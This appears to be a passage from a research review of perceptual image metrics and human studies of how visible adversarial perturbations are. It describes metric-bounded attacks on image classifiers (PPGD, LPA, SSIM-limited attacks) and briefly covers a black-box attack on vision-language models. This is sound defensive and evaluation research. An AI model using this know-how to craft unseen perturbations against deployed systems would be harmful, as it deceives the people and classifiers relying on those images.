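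Later work contradicts that last finding. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, note that as networks get stronger at vision tasks, their features eventually stop tracking perceived similarity, so a newer classifier doesn't automatically make a better perceptual metric. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether deep features are necessary. It describes each pixel with a simple linear model and averages the differences between these descriptions over the image.

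### Another meaning of "perceptual loss"

In research on attacks, "perceptual loss" can mean a distance in network features, as above, or any term in the attacker's objective meant to keep the perturbation hidden. An example of the broader use is the perceptual feature fidelity loss in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (Quan, Guo and Srivastava, 2021). Its "features" are smooth areas, edges and textures, and it is calculated without a neural network.

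It starts with a filter that responds to rapid changes in the original image, whatever their direction. Pixels with a weak response count as smooth. A pixel with a strong response counts as texture if more than 40% of the pixels around it also respond strongly, and otherwise as an edge. Each pixel then gets a weight M of 1 if it is smooth, 0.5 if it is texture and 0.3 if it is an edge:

loss = ‖M ⊙ (x − x′)‖²

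A change of 10 levels adds 100 to the loss in a smooth area, 25 in texture and 9 on an edge. Quan and colleagues chose the weights behind these numbers themselves rather than fitting them to viewers' judgments.

This is a weighted L2 distance, more like the texture-based distances in the previous section than like LPIPS. If all four pixels of the ramp have the same weight, A and B tie again.

Quan and colleagues tried the loss in attacks that use only the label a classifier chooses. Such attacks start with a large perturbation and shrink it over thousands of queries, so the perturbation is often still visible when the queries run out. After 4,800 queries in one attack, the median SSIM was 0.60 with the new loss and 0.46 with L2, at a similar peak signal-to-noise ratio. Part of this gain comes from the loss's design, because, like SSIM, it penalizes noise less in busy areas.

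A test with people is better evidence. For the master's thesis *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, Quan (2020) asked 21 volunteers which of two adversarial images looked closer to the original, for 20 photographs. They chose the image made with the new loss in 52.1% of answers and the one made with L2 in 16.9%, and couldn't decide in the other 31.0%.

The thesis calls this measure "Perceptual Loss", although its formula differs from the later one only by a division by the number of pixel values. Readers who know the term from image synthesis would expect a distance in VGG features, so it helps to check the formulas before comparing two papers that both report a perceptual loss.

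### DISTS and texture

LPIPS compares features position by position, so it gives a large distance when a patch of grass is replaced with another patch of the same lawn, even though people hardly notice the swap. *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS), which is designed to tolerate such swaps.

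DISTS takes the channels of five VGG layers and compares each one as a whole, using two terms borrowed from SSIM:

texture: t = (2μμ′ + c₁) / (μ² + μ′² + c₁)

structure: s = (2c + c₂) / (σ² + σ′² + c₂)

Here μ and μ′ are the averages of the channel for the two images, σ² and σ′² its variances, and c the covariance. The constants c₁ and c₂ are tiny. The distance is

DISTS = 1 − Σ(α·t + β·s)

summed over all channels, with learned weights α and β that add up to 1. The average of a channel records how much of a pattern the image contains but not where it is, so two patches of the same lawn score well on texture. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) lists this comparison of whole channels among the main departures from SSIM and LPIPS.

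DISTS also treats the image's own pixels as extra channels, so that only identical images have a distance of 0. To show why this matters, Ding and colleagues started from random noise and changed it step by step to minimise its distance from a photograph. They recovered the photograph with DISTS, but only most of its structure, with visible flaws, when they used LPIPS.

Ding and colleagues fitted the weights in DISTS to people's ratings of distorted photographs and to pairs of patches cut from the same texture. The table compares DISTS with older measures. The first two columns give rank correlations with viewers' judgments, where 1 means the measure and the viewers put the images in the same order. TID2013 is a standard set of rated photographs. Ding and colleagues built the texture set and had ten people rank its images.

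| Measure | TID2013 | Texture set | Agreement on BAPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.687 | – | 63.3% |
| SSIM | 0.727 | 0.307 | 64.0% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.670 | 0.392 | 69.2% |
| DISTS | 0.830 | 0.910 | 68.9% |

LPIPS ranked the TID2013 photographs slightly less accurately than peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is a pixel distance. Zhang and colleagues had reported better results on the same photographs, but they used AlexNet's unweighted features and averaged over several image sizes. DISTS has an advantage over LPIPS on rated photographs and textures, the kinds of data it was trained on. LPIPS has the same kind of advantage on BAPPS, which it was trained on, but DISTS nearly matches it there without that training.

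The tolerance of DISTS is a drawback for adversarial images. Someone who flips between two pictures of a lawn can see that the blades of grass have changed, but DISTS comes closer to measuring whether both pictures could pass as good views of the same lawn. PASS does much the same for small movements.

### DreamSim and whole images

DreamSim, from Fu and colleagues, compares whole pictures instead of patches. It runs each image through three large networks and joins their outputs into one list of numbers. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. One network, DINO, learned from images alone, and the other two are versions of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

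Fu and colleagues then adjusted the networks slightly to fit NIGHTS, a new set of human judgments of image similarity. They used an image generator to make groups of three pictures from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. The pictures in a group differ in pose, viewpoint, colour or number of objects. Viewers chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third.

DreamSim matched 96.16% of the choices in the test set, a far higher share than LPIPS matched on BAPPS, but the two figures are not comparable. Fu and colleagues began with 100,000 groups and kept only the 20,019 on which at least six viewers had voted and all had agreed. This removed the cases in which people disagree, and such cases lowered the scores on BAPPS.

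Removing the foreground of a picture reduced DreamSim's agreement with viewers more than removing the background did. Colour and layout also affected its scores.

### Shared meaning and visible difference

CLIP can serve as a metric without any adjustment. It consists of an image network and a text network that learned together from captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, define the distance between two images as

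d(x, x′) = √(1 − cos(g(x), g(x′)))

where g(x) is CLIP's list for image x. They describe such distances as good at capturing semantic similarity, meaning similarity in what the pictures show, which Lp norms and SSIM capture poorly. Their comparison uses both sets of human choices. NIGHTS covers differences such as pose and the number of objects, and BAPPS covers low-level distortions such as blur and noise. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS that other researchers hardened against attacks.

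| Measure | NIGHTS | BAPPS |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ConvNeXt version) | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 73.1% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 72.8% |

CLIP beats R-LPIPS by almost 16 points on NIGHTS but trails it by more than 4 on BAPPS. A metric can therefore be good at judging which of two pictures shows the more similar scene but worse at judging which has the milder distortion. DreamSim leads on both sets, so one metric can do both well. Adjusting CLIP to fit NIGHTS also raised its BAPPS score from 68.2% to 71.2%.

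CLIP's training may make it insensitive to some perturbations that people can see. A clean photograph of a dog on a lawn and a grainy copy of it would normally have the same caption, so training does little to make CLIP record the grain. Suppose its list had only three numbers, two for the content of the picture and one for the grain. The clean photograph might be (8, 6, 0), the grainy copy (8, 6, 1), and a clean photograph of the dog in another pose (6, 8, 0). The distance from the first photograph is 0.07 for the grainy copy and 0.20 for the other pose. The grainy copy would therefore fall within a budget of 0.1, even though its grain is plainly visible.

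Croce and colleagues did not test for this directly, and real lists have hundreds of numbers, some of which probably respond to noise. DreamSim is less prone to this problem because its designers adjusted it to match human choices, but its emphasis on the foreground could still lead it to underrate noise in the background.

This weakness hardly matters for an attacker who only has to preserve the content, like the pirate with the boxing match. But if the perturbation has to be invisible, a small distance in CLIP's features is weak evidence that people won't see it.

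## Which measures agree with human viewers on adversarial images?

No measure did best in every study that compared scores with people's judgments of adversarial images. When all the perturbations are noise-like, L2 distance ranks the images at least as well as SSIM. When the images also include moved pixels and changed colours, LPIPS does better than L2. The highest correlations come from models trained on people's ratings of the same attacks. None of the studies below tested PASS or Perceptual Image Diff, and only one tested UQI.

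The studies also asked people different questions. Some asked viewers to name the object in the picture, while others asked how bad the change looked or whether there was any change.

### Naming the object

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through the online recruitment platform Prolific. Each person labelled 25 small pictures, choosing from ten labels. Separate groups saw different versions of the same pictures. If the groups disagree about what a picture shows, the versions must look different. The researchers used this method rather than asking how similar two pictures were, because similarity can mean too many things.

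One group labelled the originals, a second labelled images from attacks meant to fool only the classifier, and a third labelled images that were about as far from the originals but designed to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Norm and pictures | Distance from the original | Originals | Attack on the classifier only | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
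| L0, handwritten digits | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, small photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, small photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The misleading L0 images are the 75 hand-edited digits mentioned earlier. A member of the team tried to make both people and the classifier read them as a different digit. People's accuracy was 3%, below the 10% expected from random guessing, which means that they saw another digit. They were also confident, with an average rating of 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 5.

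For the other two norms, the team used SSIM to steer the attacks. One attack favoured high SSIM and the other low SSIM, but both produced photographs equally far from the originals. People who saw the low-SSIM photographs made more mistakes and were less sure of their answers, with an average confidence of about 3.

These results support the earlier point that a small Lp distance does not guarantee similarity. They don't show that ordinary attacks change what people see, as Sharif and colleagues caution. The budgets for photographs were also large. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is 25.5 levels out of 255, about three times the common budget of 8/255. The researchers chose the L2 distance of 6 themselves because they found no accepted limit in earlier work.

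Correct labels show only that the object is still recognisable, which is a very loose kind of similarity. For example, people can recognise a cat in a very grainy image. The drop from 93% to 89% for L2 was not statistically significant, but with only 25 and 38 people in the two groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The two sets of altered photographs also provide indirect evidence for SSIM. At the same L2 distance, accuracy was 89% when the attack favoured a high SSIM and 57% when it favoured a low one. SSIM therefore captures something L2 misses that matters to people. But the researchers did not check whether an individual image's SSIM predicts how people label it.

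### Grading the damage

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected what they believe were the first human ratings made specifically for adversarial images. They made 360 altered images by running six gradient-based attacks at five strengths on 12 ImageNet photographs. Eighteen volunteers, under controlled lighting, compared each altered image with its original, which they knew was always on the left. They graded the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

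The team then compared the mean opinion scores with fifteen quality measures and three Lp norms. The table shows a selection. They calculated the linear correlation after fitting a curve that converts each measure's scores into grades. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the images. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the predicted grades.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Typical error, in grades |
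|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.275 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.357 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.416 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.533 |
| UQI | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.571 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.613 |
| VSI | 0.876 | 0.955 | 0.634 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.858 | 0.942 | 0.677 |
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 | 1.12 |

MAD, short for "most apparent distortion", uses one method for faint distortions and another for obvious ones. VSI gives more weight to regions likely to attract a viewer's attention.

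Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable for adversarial images and that the quality measures are a solid alternative. Their results support this for L-infinity, which had the weakest correlations of all eighteen measures even though many attacks use it to limit the size of their changes. The case against L2 is much weaker, because L2 ties with peak signal-to-noise ratio for second place in rank correlation, ahead of SSIM, UQI and every other quality measure except MAD. The two tie because peak signal-to-noise ratio is also a pixel distance and orders images of the same size exactly as L2 does.

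The heavily distorted images in the set made high correlations easier to reach. Fezza and colleagues chose attack strengths to cover the whole scale, from invisible to very annoying. The strongest FGSM setting was 0.4, which is 102 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Almost any measure can tell such an image from a barely altered one.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a measure predicts grades with a random error of 0.4 grades. The ratings in this study had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 grades, and with that spread the correlation would be

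1.3 / √(1.3² + 0.4²) = 0.96

Now suppose that all the images are close to invisible, so that their ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.3 grades. The same measure, with the same error, would have a correlation of

0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.60

Attackers who want to stay hidden care mostly about images of the second kind.

The comparison also used only 12 original photographs, so a gap like the one between 0.958 for L2 and 0.939 for SSIM might disappear or reverse with different photographs. It leaves out PASS, Perceptual Image Diff and LPIPS, all of which already existed.

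### A finer scale for faint changes

The usual five-grade scale has four grades for visible damage and one for all invisible changes. A perturbation that viewers only just miss and one that changes each pixel by a single level can both get a 5, so a model fitted to these ratings can't learn the difference.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, extended the usual scale. Viewers first looked at the original and altered images side by side for five seconds. If they saw a difference, they scored the altered image below 80 out of 100, using the four lower grades of the usual scale. If they saw none, they opened a greyscale map of the differences and amplified it step by step. The image scored 80 if a difference appeared at 5 times amplification, 85 at 10 times, 90 at 15 times and 95 at 20 times. It scored 100 if no difference was visible at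 20 times.

This helps distinguish between faint perturbations, but scores of 80 and above don't measure what people see in the picture itself. The map doesn't account for masking, so a change of 3 levels is as visible on the map in gravel as in sky. These scores are closer to viewers' estimates of pixel differences, which probably favours pixel distances in the comparison below.

The team altered 400 photographs with twelve attacks and kept the 10,586 images that fooled the classifier. Sixty observers aged 22 to 30, in four groups of 15, rated the images. Each image received 15 ratings, and each observer rated about 2,600 images. For most images, the 95% confidence interval of the average score was between 8 and 18 points wide. The averages are therefore less precise than the scale, whose upper grades are only 5 points apart.

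The rule for removing outliers is also odd. Liu and colleagues discarded any rating outside the 95% confidence interval of the image's average rating. With 15 ratings, this interval extends only about half a standard deviation on each side of the average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the rule as printed discards about 60% of them.

### How A2SM works

Liu and colleagues used these ratings to train the Attention-based Adversarial Stealthiness Assessment Model (A2SM), which predicts the score that viewers would give. It works in four steps:

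1. Two networks already trained on ImageNet extract features from both images. One is a convolutional network, which supplies local detail. The other is a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of a picture to each other.
2. A small module adjusts the local features for slightly misplaced edges, a common flaw in images from generative networks. The model then subtracts one image's features from the other's to get a difference map.
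3. Two attention modules reweight the map. One emphasises patches where the change is strong compared with the rest of the image, and the other emphasises patches that are important in the original.
4. The model predicts a score and a weight for each patch, and the final score is the weighted average.

Suppose an image has two patches, one with a score of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and the other with a score of 0.4 and a weight of 3. The final score is (0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) / 4 = 0.525, compared with 0.65 for a plain average. A visible flaw in an important place therefore lowers the score more than it does in SSIM.

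The table compares A2SM with other measures on the same adversarial images. AHIQ is an older learned metric that also combines a convolutional network with a vision transformer. TID2013, the set of rated photographs from the previous section, contains no adversarial images.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A2SM, trained on adversarial images | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| AHIQ, retrained on adversarial images | 0.976 | 0.972 |
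| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| A2SM, trained on TID2013 | 0.873 | 0.875 |
| MAD | 0.818 | 0.868 |
| SSIM | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| L2 | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| AHIQ, not retrained | 0.453 | 0.457 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.424 | 0.615 |
| L-infinity | 0.292 | 0.657 |
| L0 | 0.137 | 0.182 |

Liu and colleagues compare A2SM with LPIPS on ordinary distortions but give no LPIPS result for the adversarial images.

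Most of A2SM's advantage comes from its training data. When trained on TID2013, the same model did slightly worse than peak signal-to-noise ratio. Retraining raised AHIQ's score from 0.453 to 0.976. A2SM's attention modules, its main novelty, raised the linear correlation only from 0.973 to 0.984.

The test images also closely resemble the training images. No original photograph appears in both sets, but both contain the same twelve attacks at the same strengths, aimed at the same classifier. A model could score well by learning each attack's typical pattern and the rating viewers usually gave it. Liu and colleagues report no test on an attack left out of the training data. Such a test would be useful because accuracy collapsed on some unfamiliar attacks in the detector experiments described earlier. The correlation of 0.984 is therefore good evidence of agreement with viewers on these twelve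 attacks, but only weak evidence that the agreement would extend to a new one.

### Noise is the easy case for L2

The rank correlations in the two rating studies can be compared, and almost all are lower in the second. SSIM falls from 0.939 to 0.827, MAD from 0.973 to 0.868, L2 from 0.958 to 0.885, and L0 much further, from 0.915 to 0.182. The different scales may account for some of this, but the choice of attacks probably matters more. Fezza and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, most of which add noise across the picture. Liu and colleagues added attacks that repaint square blocks, use a generative network or strongly alter a few pixels. Attacks of this last kind have a low L0 distance but are often easy to see.

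Peak signal-to-noise ratio can rank adversarial images differently from human viewers. In one pair of images from the second study, the image produced by FGSM had a ratio of 28.35 decibels, and the one produced by a generative attack that moves pixels had 27.36. The FGSM image is the better copy by this measure, but viewers gave it an average score of 0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for the other.

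Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested an even more varied set of seven attacks, including one that shifts pixels, one that changes colours, and two of their own that limit the LPIPS distance. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared original images with their altered versions, using the same-or-different test that Zhang and colleagues had used for LPIPS. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The table gives the share of "different" answers for each attack at three budgets.

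| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Shifted pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Changed colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS, first attack (PPGD) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPIPS, second attack (LPA) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Workers also answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, so the lowest figures in the table are close to the false alarm rate. Viewers can notice perturbations at the common L-infinity budget of 8/255 even at a brief glance, and would probably notice more with more time.

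Laidlaw and colleagues compared these shares with the average distance for each attack. LPIPS based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the viewers' answers, and a version based on ResNet-50 did nearly as well. Even an untrained network correlated better than L2. This is the best evidence that LPIPS suits adversarial images, and it fits the results of the rating studies. L2 is too sensitive to shifted pixels to compare different kinds of change well, even if it orders different amounts of noise well.

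This study's version of LPIPS omits the learned weights and takes the square root of the total, so a distance of 0.5 here is not the same as 0.5 from the standard program.

### Judging the altered image alone

In all the comparisons above except the labelling study, viewers could see the original image. A guard or moderator usually can't, and two groups of researchers recently tested viewing without the original.

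*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) studied unrestricted attacks, which have no Lp budget and make changes designed to look natural. Three of the attacks recoloured photographs and three used diffusion models, a type of image generator. The 346 people who completed the study first had to pass tests for colour blindness and for understanding the task. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

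The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible only if a statistical test could rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points between the average ratings of its images and real photographs. This is stricter than the common practice of treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that the images look alike. None of the six attacks passed. Even real photographs fell short of the top rating, averaging 0.92, slightly below "probably real", in the experiment on the simplest recolouring attack. A rating for altered images therefore means little without a rating for real ones from the same viewers.

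Fazlija and colleagues also compared the ratings with fifteen full-reference metrics, and none reliably tracked the ratings across all six attacks. This is not surprising, because a full-reference metric measures how much an altered image differs from its original, such as a red car from a blue one, while the viewers judged whether the altered image looked real. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, consistently flagged the altered images from four of the six attacks, and the researchers suggest using it as a first screen before a study with people.

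*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two smaller viewer studies on attacks against language models that take images as input. In one, people saw 25 clean images and 25 images altered by the team's own attack, M-Attack-V2. The images appeared in random order, and people labelled each as perturbed or clean.

| L-infinity budget | Altered images identified | Clean images identified | Overall accuracy |
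|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 98% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 93.1% | 60% |

Guessing would give an overall accuracy of 50%, so people could still detect the attack to some extent at both budgets, even without seeing the original. But they had been told to look for perturbations, and someone scrolling past the same picture would probably miss more of them.

In the other study, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that half the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. The table also lists the L2 distances that the team reports for the same attacks in its main experiments.

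| Attack | Share of images picked | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 0.057 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 0.060 |
| M-Attack | About 30% | 0.036 |
| M-Attack-V2 | About 30% | 0.044 |

Each participant had to pick half of the images, so the shares rank the attacks but don't measure how many perturbations people would notice unprompted. All four attacks had the same L-infinity budget, yet participants picked one almost three times as often as another. L2 separates the two conspicuous attacks from the other two, but it ranks SSA-CWA slightly ahead of AnyAttack, while participants found AnyAttack much easier to spot. The test was small, with only ten participants and four attacks.

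### From a correlation to a threshold

Using a metric to limit an attack requires a threshold that is safe for each image. A high correlation with human judgments doesn't provide one, because it describes how the metric behaves across a whole collection of images.

The 0.94 correlation for LPIPS is between averages, one for each combination of attack and budget, so it hides differences between images. Suppose four images have the same LPIPS distance, but 40% of viewers notice the change in one image and nobody notices it in the other three. The average is 10%, which understates the risk of detection for an attacker who uses the first image.

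Attacks with the same LPIPS budget can also differ in how visible their changes are. At a budget of 0.5, workers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues saw a difference in 9% of the pairs from one attack and 27% of the pairs from the other. The budget is only an upper limit, so part of this gap may be because the first attack did not use all of it.

Scores also vary widely between individual images. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports the mean and standard deviation of two metrics at each L-infinity budget.

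| L-infinity budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

An LPIPS distance of 0.15 is within one standard deviation of the average at both 8/255 and 16/255. *RAID* did not test its images on viewers and does not call any of them imperceptible. According to the paper, a better score supports only the claim that the measured distortion is lower.

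The rating study by Fezza and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how strict a threshold would have to be. Suppose an attacker wants to be 95% sure that viewers would give an image an average grade of at least 4.5. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve and are equally large at all grades, the predicted grade must exceed 4.5 by 1.645 times the typical error:

- MAD: 4.5 + 1.645 × 0.275 = 4.95
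- SSIM: 4.5 + 1.645 × 0.416 = 5.18

With MAD, the attacker could use only images whose predicted grade is almost perfect. With SSIM, the required grade is above the top of the scale, so no score would be good enough, even though SSIM's correlation is 0.936. The real errors are probably smaller near the top of the scale, where grades have less room to vary, but they would be larger on new photographs than on the ones used to fit the curves.

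The average grade could be as high as 4.5 even if half of the 18 viewers saw the change. This would happen if nine viewers chose "imperceptible" and the other nine chose "perceptible, but not annoying".

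## What happens when a perceptual metric sets the limit on an attack?

Researchers mostly use perceptual metrics to score adversarial images that an attack has already made. A metric can also replace the pixel distance D in the definition of an attack, so the attacker may use any image with a good enough score. The attacker then searches within that limit for the most damaging image. This is a harder test of the metric, because the search favours changes whose visibility the metric underestimates.

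### Returning to the budget

After each step, PGD has to bring the image back within the budget. It does this by clipping each pixel under an L-infinity budget, or by scaling the whole perturbation down to the allowed length under an L2 budget. SSIM has no such simple rule, because the size of the allowed change depends on the change's pattern and on the image.

If an attacker must keep SSIM at 0.9 or higher on the four-pixel ramp from earlier sections, (100, 110, 120, 130), they can brighten all four pixels by 68 levels or darken them by 42. They can change the pixels by only 5.7 levels in the pattern of the broken ramp B (up, down, down, up). An L-infinity budget of 10 would allow 10 levels in each case.

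LPIPS is even more awkward, because the attacker has to run an image through a neural network to find out whether it is within the budget. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of returning to the budget. One is bisection, which shrinks the perturbation without changing its pattern. For example, B has an SSIM of 0.746, which is too low. Half of its perturbation gives 0.922, which is allowed. Three quarters gives 0.839 and five eighths gives 0.883, both too low. Ten tries bring the factor to within about a thousandth of the right value, 0.571, but with LPIPS each try requires a pass through the network.

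Bisection finds an allowed image but not necessarily the nearest one. The other way, based on Newton's method, looks for a nearer one by moving against the gradient g of the distance d:

x′ ← x′ − (d(x, x′) − ε + s) · g / ‖g‖²

The constant s, 0.01, pushes the image slightly past the limit. Two or three repeats are usually enough. The choice of method affects the results. In one test of the same attack on the same classifier, the classifier's accuracy was 45.2% with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method. This problem doesn't arise with L-infinity budgets, because clipping gives the exact answer.

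Many attacks avoid the problem by turning the limit into a penalty. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, maximise

L(x′, y) + λ · (SSIM(x, x′) − T)

where L is the classifier's loss and T is the SSIM they want. The weight λ rises while SSIM is below T and falls while it is above. This steers the image towards the threshold but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. Yang and colleagues also clip each image to an ordinary pixel budget, so the only hard limit in their attack is still an Lp norm.

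### Attacks limited by SSIM

Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, made SSIM easier to handle by splitting it into its brightness part S₁ and the rest, S₂:

S₁ = 1 − (μ − μ′)² / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

S₂ = 1 − ‖u − u′‖² / (‖u‖² + ‖u′‖² + C₂)

μ and μ′ are the average brightnesses of the two images, and u and u′ are the images with those averages subtracted. S₂ is therefore based on a squared L2 distance divided by a measure of the images' contrast. Hameed and György set a separate minimum for each part. If the two images being compared are not too negatively correlated, any mixture of two images that meet one of these minimums also meets it. Hameed and György add two conditions that keep the search where this holds. Each of the four conditions has its own penalty weight, which grows while the image violates the condition. The formulas use averages over the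 whole image, whereas standard SSIM uses small windows.

The SSIM attack was tested on classifiers hardened by adversarial training, starting with one for MNIST digits. PGD, limited to an L-infinity distance of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, fooled this classifier on only 7% of the digits, while the SSIM attack fooled it on almost all of them. But the SSIM attack had no pixel budget, so this result doesn't show that the defence fails against the pixel-limited attacks it was built to resist.

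The elastic net attack, which penalises a mixture of L1 (the sum of all pixel changes) and L2, is a fairer comparison because it has no fixed budget either. It fooled the classifier on every digit but ruined some of them. Hameed and György also ran a version of their own attack that starts from the elastic net result. For one handwritten 3, the two attacks produced almost the same pixel distances:

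| Attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 10.95 | 2.69 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| SSIM, started from elastic net | 10.88 | 2.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The researchers judged the first image almost unrecognisable and the second easy to read. But counting only images with an SSIM of at least 0.8 made little difference for most digits, since all three attacks still succeeded on more than 80% of them.

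It mattered more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the tests covered three defences. Feature scattering, a form of adversarial training that builds its perturbations from the network's internal features, was the strongest against PGD. It kept 59.6% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with about 47% for the other two. With no minimum SSIM, the SSIM attack fooled all three defences on every image. Its success rate against feature scattering was 10 percentage points higher than the elastic net attack's with a minimum SSIM of 0.8, and 20 points higher with a minimum of 0.9.

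Hameed and György did not ask viewers to rate the images. They judged that an SSIM of about 0.7 keeps the object recognisable, but they could still see some changes at 0.95. Their limit therefore suits an attacker who only has to preserve the content.

They also describe a much simpler use of SSIM. PGD produces a series of images on its way to the final one, and the attacker can keep whichever successful image has the highest SSIM. With a minimum SSIM of 0.8, this raised PGD's success rate by about 6 to 11 percentage points.

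### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues start from an ideal. If d\* were the true perceived difference between two images, an attacker who must stay unseen could use any image with d\* below the threshold of visibility. Nobody can compute d\*, so they replace it with their version of LPIPS. An altered image x′ counts as adversarial if

F(x′) ≠ y and ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ ε

where φ(x) is the list of scaled internal features of a network. They call this the neural perceptual threat model. The features can come from the classifier under attack or from a separate network. For evaluation, Laidlaw and colleagues always use AlexNet, so that every classifier faces the same budget.

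Their first attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), adapts PGD to this budget. It looks for the step that raises the loss most for a given change in the features. Let J be the matrix that records how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. The best small step is then proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L

Suppose an image has two pixels, and raising either one increases the loss equally. One feature responds to the first pixel with strength 4, and another responds to the second pixel with strength 1. FGSM would change both pixels by the same amount, but PPGD changes the second pixel 16 times as much as the first because the features respond less to it. This hides the perturbation well if people are also less sensitive to the second pixel. Otherwise, the metric underestimates how visible the change is. Croce and colleagues note that LPIPS is open to attack.

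For a real image, J is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the step with five iterations of a standard method for solving linear equations. If it uses bisection to bring the image back within the budget, each step takes about 20 forward passes through a network, compared with one for PGD.

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a penalty:

maximise L(x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

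The penalty is zero while the image is within the budget. LPA starts with a penalty weight of 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a round of optimisation ends with the image outside the budget. If the image is still outside after five rounds, LPA moves it back with Newton's method.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how often each attack fooled a classifier trained against that same attack. The table shows these success rates alongside the results of their viewer study, at budgets where similar shares of viewers noticed a change.

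| Attack | Viewers who saw a difference | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2, medium budget | 12% | 59.0% |
| PPGD, budget 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA, budget 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |

The LPIPS attacks fooled classifiers more often than other attacks of similar visibility. The figures also depend on how well a classifier can learn to resist each attack, so they don't measure attack strength alone.

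### Making the distance the objective

A fixed perceptual budget is awkward because the attack has to keep returning to it. Rony and colleagues avoid this by minimising the distance and treating the wrong label as the condition:

minimise D(x, x′) subject to m(x′) < 0

The margin m is the correct label's score minus the best other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 12 and the next two score 5 and 2, m is (12 − 5) / (12 − 2) = 0.7. The margin is negative when the classifier gives a wrong label.

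Their method is an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight of a condition during the search. At each step, the attack reduces D plus a weighted penalty on m, and moves the weight towards the penalty's current slope. With their starting values, the weight is 1 and the slope is 2.6 at m = 0.7, so the weight rises and the attack puts more emphasis on getting a wrong label. If m were −0.5, the slope would be 0.44, so the weight would fall and the attack would put more emphasis on reducing D. A running average keeps the weight from changing abruptly. An attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner instead finds a good weight by trial and error, running the whole search up to nine times.

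The method only requires D to have a gradient, so it works for L1, L2, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS. Rony and colleagues change only D and the size of the first step when they switch between distances. The table gives the median distances for the two perceptual measures, averaged over three classifiers for each image set. Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

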